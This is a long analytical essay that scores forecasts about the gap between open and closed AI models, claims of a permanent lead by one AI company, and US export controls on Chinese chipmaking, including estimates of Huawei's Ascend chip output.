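All these lags run from one public release to another, so they leave out the time a developer spends testing a finished model. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. The lag matters because it gives governments time to assess a new ability before anyone can download it, as Epoch AI's researchers wrote in 2024.

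### The open lead moves to China

Sernau called Meta "the one clear winner" from the spread of open models, because volunteers were improving its design for free. Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also expected the company to lead. In November 2024, TIME wrote that the gap between open and closed models could shrink further if Llama 4 was open. The gap shrank within weeks, for reasons unrelated to Llama 4.

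The best Chinese open model passed the best American one on Arena in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) dates the change from Arena's ratings and finds a similar one on the Artificial Analysis index. Chinese open models passed American ones in total downloads in late July 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models.

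Developers built 44% of new adapted models on Meta's Llama in August 2024, but only 11% by February 2026. The share built on Alibaba's Qwen rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. This undermines Sernau's view that whoever owned the base model would own the ecosystem. A LoRA correction is made for one particular set of parameters, so developers who moved to Qwen had to redo much of their tuning. But tuning was cheap, as Sernau himself had pointed out, so it was easy to switch.

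The download counts are only a rough measure of use. Automated systems download the same files repeatedly, and a company that downloads a model once counts once, even if it serves millions of people. Lambert also campaigns for more American investment in open models, so a Chinese lead helps his case. But the shift was even larger on OpenRouter, which measures text processed. Chinese models' share of open-model use there rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months.

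*AI 2027* did not predict this either. It forecast China's lag in some detail, but open models play no part in its story. According to *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI*, the phrase "open source" appears in it only once.

The gap between open and closed models now depends heavily on what a few Chinese companies decide to release, and some of them already keep models closed. Epoch AI's data lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, and Qwen 3.6 Plus, from March 2026, as available only through the company's service. 01.AI also kept Yi-Large closed in May 2024. Withholding these models has so far had little effect on the measured lag. Qwen 3.6 Plus scores 149.1, and three weeks later Moonshot released the open Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6. If Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek also stopped publishing their best weights, open models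 could fall well behind without any change in what Chinese developers can build.

### Scoring both camps

Sernau forecast that open models would "eventually eclipse" OpenAI's unless OpenAI changed its stance. The forecast sets no date, so it can't be proved wrong, and OpenAI did change its stance a little. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that scores 140.8 on the ECI, two days before it released GPT-5, which scores 150. Sernau's claims about 2023 and about Google's prospects are easier to judge. Google and OpenAI alternated in first place on reasoning benchmarks in 2025, according to Cloutier and colleagues.

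| Forecast | Horizon | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sernau, April 2023: small open models already "largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT" | 2023 | Wrong |
| Sernau: neither Google nor OpenAI positioned to win | None | Wrong so far |
| Sernau: open models to "eventually eclipse" OpenAI's | None | Too vague to score |
| Zuckerberg, July 2024: Llama to become the most advanced in the industry | From 2025 | Wrong |
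| Aschenbrenner, June 2024: open models' good standing to change "fairly dramatically" | About mid-2026 | Partly right: the gap grew in points, but the lag was four to six months |

Open models have drawn level with closed ones for a few weeks, as Llama 3.1 405B did, or led on a particular test, as Kimi K3 did, and then fallen behind again when a closed developer released something better. Both sides had forecast a lasting outcome. The forecast that open models would never catch up fails whenever one reaches the level of the previous year's best closed model, while the forecast that they would catch up for good fails at the next closed release. Since mid-2024, a forecast that open models would keep trailing by less than a year would have been more accurate than either.

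## Forecasts that one company would gain a permanent lead

Some forecasters have expected one company, or a few, to get so far ahead that nobody could catch up. They reason that the best model brings in money, data and researchers and speeds up research, all of which help to build the next model. Two influential statements of this view date from April and June 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 had no close rival.

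### Anthropic's pitch to investors

In April 2023 TechCrunch obtained a pitch deck that Anthropic had written for a funding round. AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023) relayed TechCrunch's report. Anthropic told investors that its future models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy", and that it believed "companies that train the best 2025/26 models" would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

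Anthropic had a financial interest in saying so. It wanted to raise $5 billion over two years, and investors who believed that newcomers would have no chance after 2026 had a reason to invest early. It was also far from leading. It had released its first Claude chatbot only the month before, and Claude 2, released in July, scored nearly seven points below GPT-4 on the ECI.

The deck described "Claude-next", a model that Anthropic planned as its way to the frontier. It would cost a billion dollars and take about 10²⁵ operations to train. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-4 had already used about twice as many. In 2026 DeepSeek, which trailed the leading developers, trained V4 Pro with slightly fewer than 10²⁵ operations, according to Epoch AI, and that model scores 23 points above GPT-4.

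Anthropic's forecast was about companies, in the plural, so it would still be right if two or three companies kept overtaking one another. Anthropic also said rivals would be unable to catch up in the cycles after the 2025/26 models, so most of the forecast can't be checked until 2027 or later.

### "Totally hopeless"

When Sam Altman visited India in June 2023, Rajan Anandan, a former head of Google's business there, asked him how an Indian team might build a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that other products can build on. Altman replied that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models", but that it was the team's job to try anyway, according to Zee News. The question was about a start-up with roughly $10 million, the columnist Chetan Bhagat (2023) wrote in *Sam Altman isn’t totally wrong. Five reasons why India lags in innovation*.

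Altman returned to India in February 2025, two weeks after DeepSeek released R1. According to Storyboard18, he said that people had perhaps taken the remark out of context. He still thought it was expensive to stay at the frontier of pre-trained models, which learn mainly by predicting text. But because of progress in distillation and small models, he now considered training a reasoning model "doable", though not cheap.

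Altman has been right about the start-up in the question, which had a budget of $10 million, because every company that has led the ECI has spent far more than that. DeepSeek's 2.788 million chip-hours for V3 would cost about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. The start-up could have paid for that training run, but not for the experiments behind it or for DeepSeek's stock of chips, which Amodei valued at about $1 billion. If Altman had meant that nobody could compete with OpenAI, he would have been wrong within nine months, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4.

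### How a lead could compound

A leading company can use its revenue to buy chips for the next training run. Its customers' requests show where the model fails, and some can become training data. Good researchers want to work with the best models and the most chips. The company can also use its own AI, possibly before outsiders have access to it, to write code and run experiments for the next model.

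Followers have advantages too, such as distillation and hiring the leader's staff. A simple model shows how the two sides compare. Suppose that each point of lead lets the leader gain an extra *a* points a month, while each point of lag lets the follower recover *c* points a month. A gap that starts at *G* points will, after *t* months, be

*G* × e^((*a* − *c*)*t*).

If *a* is 0.15 and *c* is 0.05, the gap doubles about every seven months. If the values are swapped, the gap halves about every seven months, whatever its initial size. Forecasts of a permanent lead usually describe what makes *a* large but contain little about *c*.

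If two companies go through the same feedback loop and neither learns from the other, the follower reaches each stage a fixed time after the leader, even while the gap between their scores grows. The lag in months grows only if the leader takes something away from the follower, such as customers, scarce chips or researchers. But if AI made research ten times as fast, even a constant six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace.

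A lead compounds only if the same company stays ahead through several generations of models while its nearest rival falls further behind. Revenue, chips and researchers should also become more concentrated in that company.

OpenAI had an early lead with ChatGPT, but by May 2026 Anthropic had more revenue. Anthropic was earning at a rate of $47 billion a year, up from $4 billion the previous July, according to Tech Brew. OpenAI's rate was estimated at $30 billion to $33 billion, and the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the company as "playing catch-up". OpenAI earned less even though its general model had the highest score on the ECI that month.

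Researchers also moved. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, among them Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice-president of research.

More compute did not guarantee a better model either. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used over seven times as much compute to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5. GPT-5 came out four weeks later and scored three points higher. Epoch AI labels both estimates speculative, but even a large error would leave Grok 4 with more training compute.

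### Who has led since GPT-4

GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days, from its release on 14 March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models from then until June 2026, which held first place for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had "changed hands 17 times", but Epoch AI was counting models, and the new leader often came from the same company as the old one. Epoch AI's September 2026 data also lists 17 leading models after GPT-4, yet first place passed from one company to another only nine times. OpenAI held it for about 80% of the time between February 2024 and June 2026, including three stretches of six to seven months. The seven-week figure therefore makes the competition between companies look more even than it was.

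Some of the nine changes were also too small to mean much. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points. If a new leader must lead by more than one point, the number of changes between companies falls to six, and OpenAI's first lead lasts 15 months, until Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. The latest of the nine, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed GPT-5.5 Pro in June 2026, depends on the edition of the index. Fable 5 was 0.3 points behind in the edition Epoch AI used to count the leaders and 0.8 points ahead in the September edition.

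The distance to the nearest rival tests compounding more directly than the number of changes does. The table below uses the September scores and converts points into months at Epoch AI's rates of progress, 6 points a year before September 2024 and 14 since. "Outsider" means any developer other than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

| Date | Leader | Lead over nearest rival company | Lead over best outsider |
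|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | OpenAI | 5.1 points, 10 months | 8.2 points, 16 months (Mistral) |
| End of 2024 | OpenAI | 7.5 points, 6 months | 9.6 points, 8 months (DeepSeek) |
| End of 2025 | OpenAI | 2.0 points, 2 months | 8.2 points, 7 months (xAI) |
| End of August 2026 | Anthropic | 0.8 points, under 1 month | 5.2 points, 4 months (Moonshot) |

Measured in months, both gaps shrank at every step, and measured in points, both were smaller in August 2026 than at the end of 2023. A compounding lead should have made them grow. However, comparing only four dates can miss large leads that did not last. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, it was 5.8 points ahead of Anthropic's best model, equal to about five months of progress, but Anthropic closed that gap in under seven weeks.

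### The lead in autumn 2026

OpenAI regained first place in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166 against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. But Fable 5.1 led by three points on software tests, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. In October, Astra shared first place with Claude Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied Fable 5.1, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

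Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that it scored 174 on the ECI, five points above Astra's updated score of 169. That was more than Epoch AI's earlier trend would have predicted. The lead seems to have been brief. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable 5.2 on the ECI later that month.

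First place also changed hands on the Artificial Analysis index, where Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported Fable 5.2's score as 65, and Mowshowitz put GPT-6.2 Astra three points behind it. Which company led in late November therefore depended on the measure.

Epoch AI's scoring method now also gives the probability that one model is more capable than another, which is more informative than a ranking when scores are close. It gave Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1. Forecasters could use such a probability to define when a company "leads".

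### Three different claims

The evidence so far contradicts the claim that one company will lead permanently. OpenAI had the best opportunity, with nearly a year alone in first place and the best-known product, but it lost the lead to Anthropic and later to Google. A future leader might keep its position.

The claim that a small group will lead and outsiders cannot enter has more support. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have held first place on the ECI since GPT-4. Zuckerberg expected Llama to join them, but it did not. The cost of competing has also risen sharply. In 2023 Anthropic planned to raise $5 billion over two years, and in May 2026 it raised $65 billion in a single round.

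But outsiders have come close. Grok 4 was 0.6 points behind the leader in July 2025, although xAI then fell back. At the end of August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was level with Google's best public model. By then five outsiders (Moonshot, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta) had each released a model that scored higher than any model from 2025. Thinking Machines, a newer company, had matched GPT-5 eleven months after GPT-5 was released.

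Anthropic's own history is also evidence against the idea that other companies can't catch up with the leading group. Anthropic was well behind when it wrote the pitch deck, but it took first place less than eleven months after TechCrunch's report.

A third claim, not yet settled, is that a lead will become permanent once AI does most AI research. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published a report on how much AI was speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #194* that many people responded by moving their forecasts earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, now expected an "intelligence explosion", a rapid cycle of AI improving AI, in 2027. Mowshowitz thought the risk was real but that people had changed their forecasts too much, and he advised them to prepare for a mostly normal 2029 as well.

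Those forecasts are about the speed of research, and faster research would not necessarily give one company a lasting lead. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had AI systems that were similarly good at research, they could all speed up together. Fable 5.2's high score is weak evidence that Anthropic's lead had begun to compound, since Bogaart and colleagues called it "just one data point" and OpenAI apparently matched it within weeks. The evidence would be stronger if a company's AI did most of its research and its nearest rival then fell further behind over at least two generations of models. If the company delayed its releases, the widening gap might take longer to appear in public scores.

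Anthropic's 2023 forecast was mainly about a small group of companies rather than a single company. It set no end date, but two years after the 2025/26 models would be a reasonable time to test it. If a company other than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google leads the ECI by more than a point before the end of 2028, the forecast will have been wrong. So far other companies are getting closer to the leaders, but one would expect them to fall further behind if the leaders were becoming impossible to catch.

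| Forecast | Horizon | Verdict at December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2023: companies with the best 2025/26 models "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" | Cycles after 2025/26 | Not yet decided |
| Altman, June 2023: "totally hopeless" to compete with OpenAI, for a start-up with about $10 million | None | Right so far |
| The same remark, read as applying to every rival | None | Wrong |

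## Forecasts that export controls would hold back Chinese chip technology

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google depend on chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan with machines from the Dutch company ASML. The United States has tried for years to keep the best chips and machines out of China. Officials and analysts who predicted how this would affect Chinese chipmaking often conflated three claims: that China could not make an advanced chip, that it could not make one well, and that its chips would stay behind Nvidia's. The first claim has fared much worse than the other two.

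### What the controls block

Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process by a length in nanometres. A smaller number means smaller circuits and more powerful chips, though the number is now only a label. A lithography machine draws the circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer. The most precise machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML sells them, for around $250 million each. ASML told Reuters that it had never sold one to a customer in China (*Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power*, 2025).

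Gregory Allen's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published by CSIS, describes the rules of 7 October 2022, which went well beyond EUV. The rules blocked AI chips that exceeded both 300 trillion operations a second and a connection speed of 600 gigabytes a second. They also blocked the software for designing such chips, the tools for making processors at about 16 nanometres or below, and the parts Chinese companies would need to build those tools themselves. Factories outside China had to comply too, because every advanced factory used American equipment.

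| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The Netherlands, under American pressure, blocks the sale of an EUV machine to China |
| October 2022 | The United States restricts advanced AI chips, design software, chipmaking tools and their parts |
| October 2023 | It extends the chip limits to Nvidia's A800 and H800 |
| December 2024 | It adds high-bandwidth memory |
| January 2025 | It requires licences for advanced chips worldwide, a rule that the next administration declines to enforce |
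| November 2026 | It repeals that rule and restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries |

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the latest change to the export controls. The Trump administration also loosened them at one point by letting Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip well above the earlier limit.

### What officials and analysts expected in 2022

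Sullivan (2022) stated the aim of the controls in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, three weeks before the rules appeared. He said the United States had previously tried to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" in certain key technologies, but that for advanced chips "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible." He gave no size or date for the lead, so his statement can't be scored as a forecast.

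Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department official in charge of the controls, said at the Washington think tank CNAS on 27 October 2022 that the limits on tools and parts were "precluding them from advancing to the most advanced levels for semiconductors" (*A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez*). He said the threshold for processors was 14 nanometres and below.

Allen went further, calling the policy "strangling with an intent to kill" and writing that the United States was trying to put the 14-nanometre production line of SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, "out of business". He reasoned that an advanced factory needs its suppliers' engineers on site to repair and adjust the tools. Without those engineers and the suppliers' spare parts, SMIC might have to slow or halt production. He also expected Washington to keep its limits on chip performance fixed, so that the gap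 would "grow over time as the world advances and China remains stuck behind".

Chinese companies had been buying tools far faster than they needed them, and he cautioned that the full consequences of this hoarding were "not yet clear". He also described how China could get around the controls by designing its own chips and making them at home with older technology. He thought this would be complicated, expensive and risky, and expected the limits on tools to prevent it.

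Almost nobody said how long China would be held back. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* described a policy planned for five years or longer, so late 2027 would be the earliest fair date to judge it as a whole.

### Huawei's 7-nanometre phone chip

Huawei took less than a year to follow the route that Allen had described. In August 2023, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, the company released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone whose main chip SMIC had made at 7 nanometres. Bloomberg Law's *Raimondo Says Huawei’s Chip Breakthrough Is Years Behind US Tech* (2024) described the technology as "generations ahead of where the US hoped to halt China’s advances".

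Part of the mistake was underestimating how advanced SMIC already was. Allen wrote that SMIC had reached mass production at 14 nanometres only in 2022. But in July of that year the analysis firm TechInsights had reported that SMIC was already making a 7-nanometre chip for mining bitcoin. A phone processor is much more complicated than a mining chip, but the rules came too late to keep SMIC from learning the 7-nanometre process.

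SMIC did not need EUV for this. The closest spacing at which a lithography machine can print parallel lines in one exposure is about

λ / (2 × NA),

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The best machines of the previous generation, called immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV), use light of 193 nanometres and put a layer of water under the lens to raise NA to 1.35. Their limit is about 72 nanometres. EUV machines use light of 13.5 nanometres with an NA of 0.33, which gives about 20.

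The finest wiring in a 7-nanometre chip has lines about 40 nanometres apart. An EUV machine can print them in one exposure. With DUV, a chipmaker can print every second line, 80 nanometres apart, then shift the pattern by 40 nanometres and print the rest. Some layers need more than two rounds. TSMC began making 7-nanometre chips this way in 2018, a year before EUV entered commercial use, so a forecaster in 2022 had good reason to think SMIC could do it too.

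The extra rounds make more chips faulty, because each round has to line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres and can introduce defects. Suppose that a chip has ten fine layers and that every round leaves 99% of chips working. About 90% of the chips would work with one round per layer, compared with about 74% with three. The extra rounds also take machine time, so a factory finishes fewer wafers.

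Defects ruin a larger share of large chips than of small ones. If defects fall at random, the share of chips that work is e^(−*AD*), where *A* is the chip's area and *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 82% of chips with an area of one square centimetre work, but only 30% of chips with an area of six square centimetres do. Phone chips are close to the smaller size and AI chips to the larger one. SMIC doesn't publish its yields, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why a working phone chip was weak evidence that SMIC could make AI chips cheaply.

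### "Years behind"

In April 2024 Raimondo told *60 Minutes* that Huawei's chip was "years behind what we have in the United States", as Quartz reported. She was right, since TSMC's 7-nanometre process was already five years old when Huawei's phone came out, and TechSpot put SMIC's version about 10% behind it. Apple was already selling phones with 3-nanometre chips, which were designed in the United States but made by TSMC in Taiwan.

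She also said that the chip showed the controls "are working", but SMIC had been years behind before the controls, so a five-year lag doesn't show that they caused it. By Allen's dates, SMIC had reached 14 nanometres eight years after Intel, which would mean the lag had shrunk.

The gap has since grown again. Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published by the AI Futures Project, still gave 7 nanometres as China's most advanced process in June 2026, when TSMC was producing chips at 2 nanometres. That put China about eight years behind TSMC, up from five in 2023. Low and colleagues argue that China cannot effectively go below 7 nanometres without EUV. The stall is better evidence for the controls than anything Raimondo could point to in 2024, although the most important measure is probably the ban on EUV, which predates the rules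 she was defending.

### Huawei's AI chips against Nvidia's

SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip on a 7-nanometre process. The Ascend 910C, which Huawei began shipping widely in 2025, puts two 910B-type dies in one package, so most of its extra performance comes from more silicon rather than a better manufacturing process. Heim estimates that a Chinese company would need about three 910Cs to replace one Nvidia B200.

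In September 2025, Huawei announced that its 950 series, planned for 2026, would perform one quadrillion operations a second at 8-bit precision, a low-precision format common in AI work. Nvidia's figure for the H100, which dates from 2022, is about two quadrillion. Huawei planned to double the 950's speed in its next chip, the 960, which would match the H100 on this measure about five years after the H100 came out.

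*China's AI superchip set to reshape the 'arms race'* (Thompson, 2026) reported that Huawei had brought forward the release of one version, the 960DT, to early 2027, and described it as a rival to Nvidia's current models. The companies' specifications don't support that comparison. *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal article published by Hindustan Times in November 2026, said the chips Huawei plans to release from 2027 to 2029 will still trail Nvidia's best.

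Huawei compensates by linking many chips into clusters, which it says come close to the best American hardware. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) also reported that Huawei was using memory of its own design, which matters because the controls now cover foreign high-bandwidth memory.

Software is a separate obstacle. In 2022 Nvidia had about 95% of AI chip sales in China, which Allen attributed partly to Nvidia's programming system, CUDA. Customers who leave CUDA have to solve many hard problems that it already solves. Chinese developers have made the most progress with inference, which means running a finished model. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* that a widely used open-source program can run DeepSeek's V4 Pro on several Ascend chips.

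Training has been harder to move to Chinese chips. The Wall Street Journal found that China's top developers still relied on Nvidia to train their flagship models, especially in the intensive early stages. It also reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was training its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. If V5 is strong and DeepSeek trained it mostly on those chips, the claim that Chinese chips cannot train a frontier model will be wrong, even if each chip is still years behind Nvidia's.

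### Forecasts of a Chinese EUV machine

ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001 and shipped early machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not use its machines for commercial production until 2019. Forecasters who give different dates for a Chinese EUV machine are often referring to different stages of development.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, suggested in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind, and said in April 2025 that it would need "many, many years" to develop EUV technology. Eight months later, Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, probably before Fouquet's April remark. Two people with knowledge of the project said former ASML engineers had built it, partly with components from older ASML machines. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but it had not made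 a working chip. The government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

Reuters compared 2030 with the decade that analysts had expected China to need to match the West, and suggested that China might be years ahead of schedule. But matching the West requires more than a prototype that produces a few working chips in 2030. Such a prototype could still be many years from commercial use, since ASML took about 18 years to get from its prototype to commercial use. The news therefore doesn't contradict Fouquet's forecast of "many, many years", though that forecast is too vague to be easily proved wrong.

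Low and colleagues avoided this problem by specifying that they were forecasting when Chinese machines capable of 5 nanometres or better would be in large-scale commercial use. They used ASML's history as a baseline and forecast the late 2030s. They expected immersion DUV machines good enough for 7-nanometre production in the mid-2030s. China has the advantages of strong state support and of knowing that EUV works and roughly how. But ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, and each of its EUV machines has more than 100,000 components. The baseline also comes from a single company, because no other has built commercial EUV machines.

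They criticised other forecasts for loose wording. In March 2026, for example, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted "pre-commercial" Chinese EUV machines by 2030. That term could have described ASML's machines from 2006 to 2019, so the forecast could come true while China was still far from a usable machine.

Later estimates were no more optimistic about China. *China 15 years behind in developing top chipmaking tools*, a September 2026 article by Kyriasoglou and Engle, quoted Frank Rohmund of Zeiss, the German company that makes the optics for ASML's machines. He called 15 years a "reasonable assumption" for China's lag. The article also cited UBS analysts who thought China was at least a decade away. Zeiss knows the hardest part of the machine better than almost anyone, but it has a commercial reason to argue that China is no threat, because Rohmund opposes tighter controls on older machines.

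An analyst cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* reached nearly the same figure by comparing China's progress with ASML's. ASML needed another 15 years after 2004 to reach commercial production, so at the same pace China would reach it in 2041. The same comparison puts China 22 years behind ASML today. Headlines that describe China as "15 years behind" in EUV therefore present a forecast of the time still needed as if it were the current gap.

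In the autumn of 2026 a Chinese start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt EUV light source and promised to commercialise it in three to five years. Commercial machines need roughly 500 watts, according to ANI's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes that the start-up seems to measure power where the light is produced, while ASML measures it further along, after some has been lost. Even on the start-up's figures, the device resembles Western sources from 2007 to 2012, and a light source is only one part of an EUV machine.

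The DUV forecast may be tested earlier. Potkin reported on 28 July 2026, in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*, that a state-owned company in Shanghai had begun mass production of immersion DUV machines. The Information, a technology news site, put the planned output at about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Potkin's source said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan said that making a handful of machines is different from making ones that can run reliably through thousands of wafers. If SMIC is making 7-nanometre chips in volume on these machines by 2030, Low and colleagues will have been about five years too pessimistic about China.

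### Whether the aim was to slow or to stop

Defenders of the controls reply that nobody expected them to stop China. In *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work* (The Wire China, June 2026), Estevez described the controls as barriers "to slow a potential adversary down". He said officials had known there would not be "a huge gap" in AI but had wanted to keep the gap as big as they could.

Some of the original statements fit this account. Sullivan spoke of a lead, which implies that China would keep advancing. Estevez's 2022 wording fits less well, because "precluding" China from the most advanced levels means keeping it from reaching them, not just delaying it. Analysts at the time also thought the aim went beyond delay. CSIS's *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls* found that the rules "explicitly establish a point beyond which they seek to stop China’s advancement" and also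 sought to degrade China's existing capabilities.

After Huawei's phone came out, it became more common to talk about slowing China down. On 17 October 2023, the day of the first big revision to the controls, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS (2023) wrote that "America cannot stop China from developing or accessing advanced chips" and that the question was how long it could slow China down. In 2024 Raimondo called trying to hold China back a "fool's errand". The reply is therefore fair to Sullivan, but it is partly hindsight as a description of what everyone expected in 2022.

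The claim that the controls would slow China is also hard to test, because it requires an estimate of how fast China would have moved without them. The best evidence for it comes from people close to the Chinese effort, who told Reuters that the restrictions had slowed China's progress for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. Rohmund argues that restrictions instead speed up Chinese innovation. Estevez answers that China had already set out to replace foreign technology in its 2015 plan, *Made in China 2025*.

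His answer fits chips in general better than it fits EUV. Reuters traces the Shenzhen project to a programme that began about 2019 and included a drive to recruit chip experts working abroad. In 2018 the United States had begun pressing the Dutch to block EUV sales, and in 2019 it put Huawei on its trade blacklist. The controls may well have slowed Chinese production in the short run while giving China a stronger reason to build EUV machines itself. Which effect is larger depends on when a commercial Chinese EUV machine appears.

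### Scores for the three claims

| Claim | Forecast | Verdict at December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China cannot make it | Allen, October 2022: controls threaten to close SMIC's 14-nanometre line and leave China "stuck behind" | Wrong on the process: SMIC made 7-nanometre phone chips within a year |
| China cannot make it | Estevez, October 2022: China precluded from "the most advanced levels" | Partly right: China passed the 14-nanometre threshold but has not matched the leading processes |
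| China cannot make it | ASML's chief executive, 2024: 10 to 15 years behind | Not yet decided |
| China cannot make it | People close to the Shenzhen project, December 2025: working chips from the EUV prototype by about 2030 | Not yet decided |
| China cannot make it | Low and colleagues, June 2026: commercial EUV in the late 2030s, immersion DUV in the mid-2030s | Not yet decided; DUV could come early |
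| China cannot make it well | Raimondo, April 2024: Huawei's chip "years behind" | Right: about five years at its release |
| China will stay behind Nvidia | The Wall Street Journal, November 2026, from published specifications: Huawei's planned chips still trail Nvidia's best | Right for the chips on sale; not yet decided for those due from 2027 to 2029 |

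## Forecasts of how many AI chips China would make

Chips that trail Nvidia's by several years can still matter if a country makes enough of them. In 2025 officials and analysts began predicting how many Ascend chips Huawei could produce. Their forecasts for that year differed by a factor of four. Several of the forecasters also had views on whether the export controls should be kept, tightened or loosened.

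### The forecasts for 2025

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for the controls, gave the lowest figure. He told a House subcommittee that Huawei's capacity to make Ascend chips in 2025 would be "at or below 200,000", according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported on 12 June that he was responding to lawmakers who feared China was gaining ground. A low figure suggested that his department's rules were working, but he also warned against "a false sense of security".

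Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at SemiAnalysis forecast in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Huawei would make 805,000 Ascend chips that year, 653,000 of them 910Cs. That was about four times the figure of 200,000, which they called "significantly off the mark". They were also arguing for tighter US export controls on memory.

Patel and colleagues were right. The research firm IDC counted about 812,000 Huawei chips shipped in China in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000. Patel and colleagues had the advantage of publishing in September, with two-thirds of the year gone, but Kessler also testified after months of production. IDC later put Huawei's shipments for the first half of 2025 at more than 300,000, so Huawei had probably passed his full-year figure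 before he testified.

Kessler's testimony was about how many chips Huawei could make and deliver, and Huawei delivered about four times his maximum. His forecast might look more accurate if it counted only chips made entirely in China, but estimates differ on how many of the 2025 chips used dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) that TSMC had made and Huawei had stockpiled. Patel and colleagues thought SMIC was making enough dies that year for a million 910Cs and almost half a million of the simpler 910Bs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) suggested that SMIC might have made few or none of the 910-series dies.

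The Council's own forecast, published in December 2025, was also too low. Its median scenario had Huawei making 400,000 chips in 2025. Its "aggressive" scenario had 800,000, which the Council called "double the highest public estimates". However, SemiAnalysis had published a figure of 805,000 three months earlier. The Council said SemiAnalysis had estimated 200,000 to 300,000 for 2025, apparently by mistake, because SemiAnalysis had given nearly that range for 2026.

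### How a forecaster gets to a number

A forecast of chip output starts with the number of silicon wafers a factory processes. Each wafer holds a certain number of dies, and the yield is the share of them that work. The 910C needs two working dies in one package, along with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Annual output is therefore the smaller of

(wafers × dies per wafer × yield) / 2

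and

memory stacks / 8.

Packaging capacity can also set a limit, and some packages fail, but the example here leaves both out.

Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. If a tenth of that went to Ascend chips, Huawei would get 72,000 wafers a year. A 910C die measures about 665 square millimetres by Epoch AI's figures, so about 80 fit on a standard wafer, which gives 5.76 million dies a year. If 30% of them worked, Huawei would have enough for 864,000 chips at two dies each. The share of wafers and the yield are illustrative, because SMIC publishes neither. Patel and colleagues also expected Chinese factories to make about 2 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026, enough for 250,000 chips at eight stacks each.

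| Case | Chips the dies allow | Chips the memory allows | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% yield, 2 million stacks | 864,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
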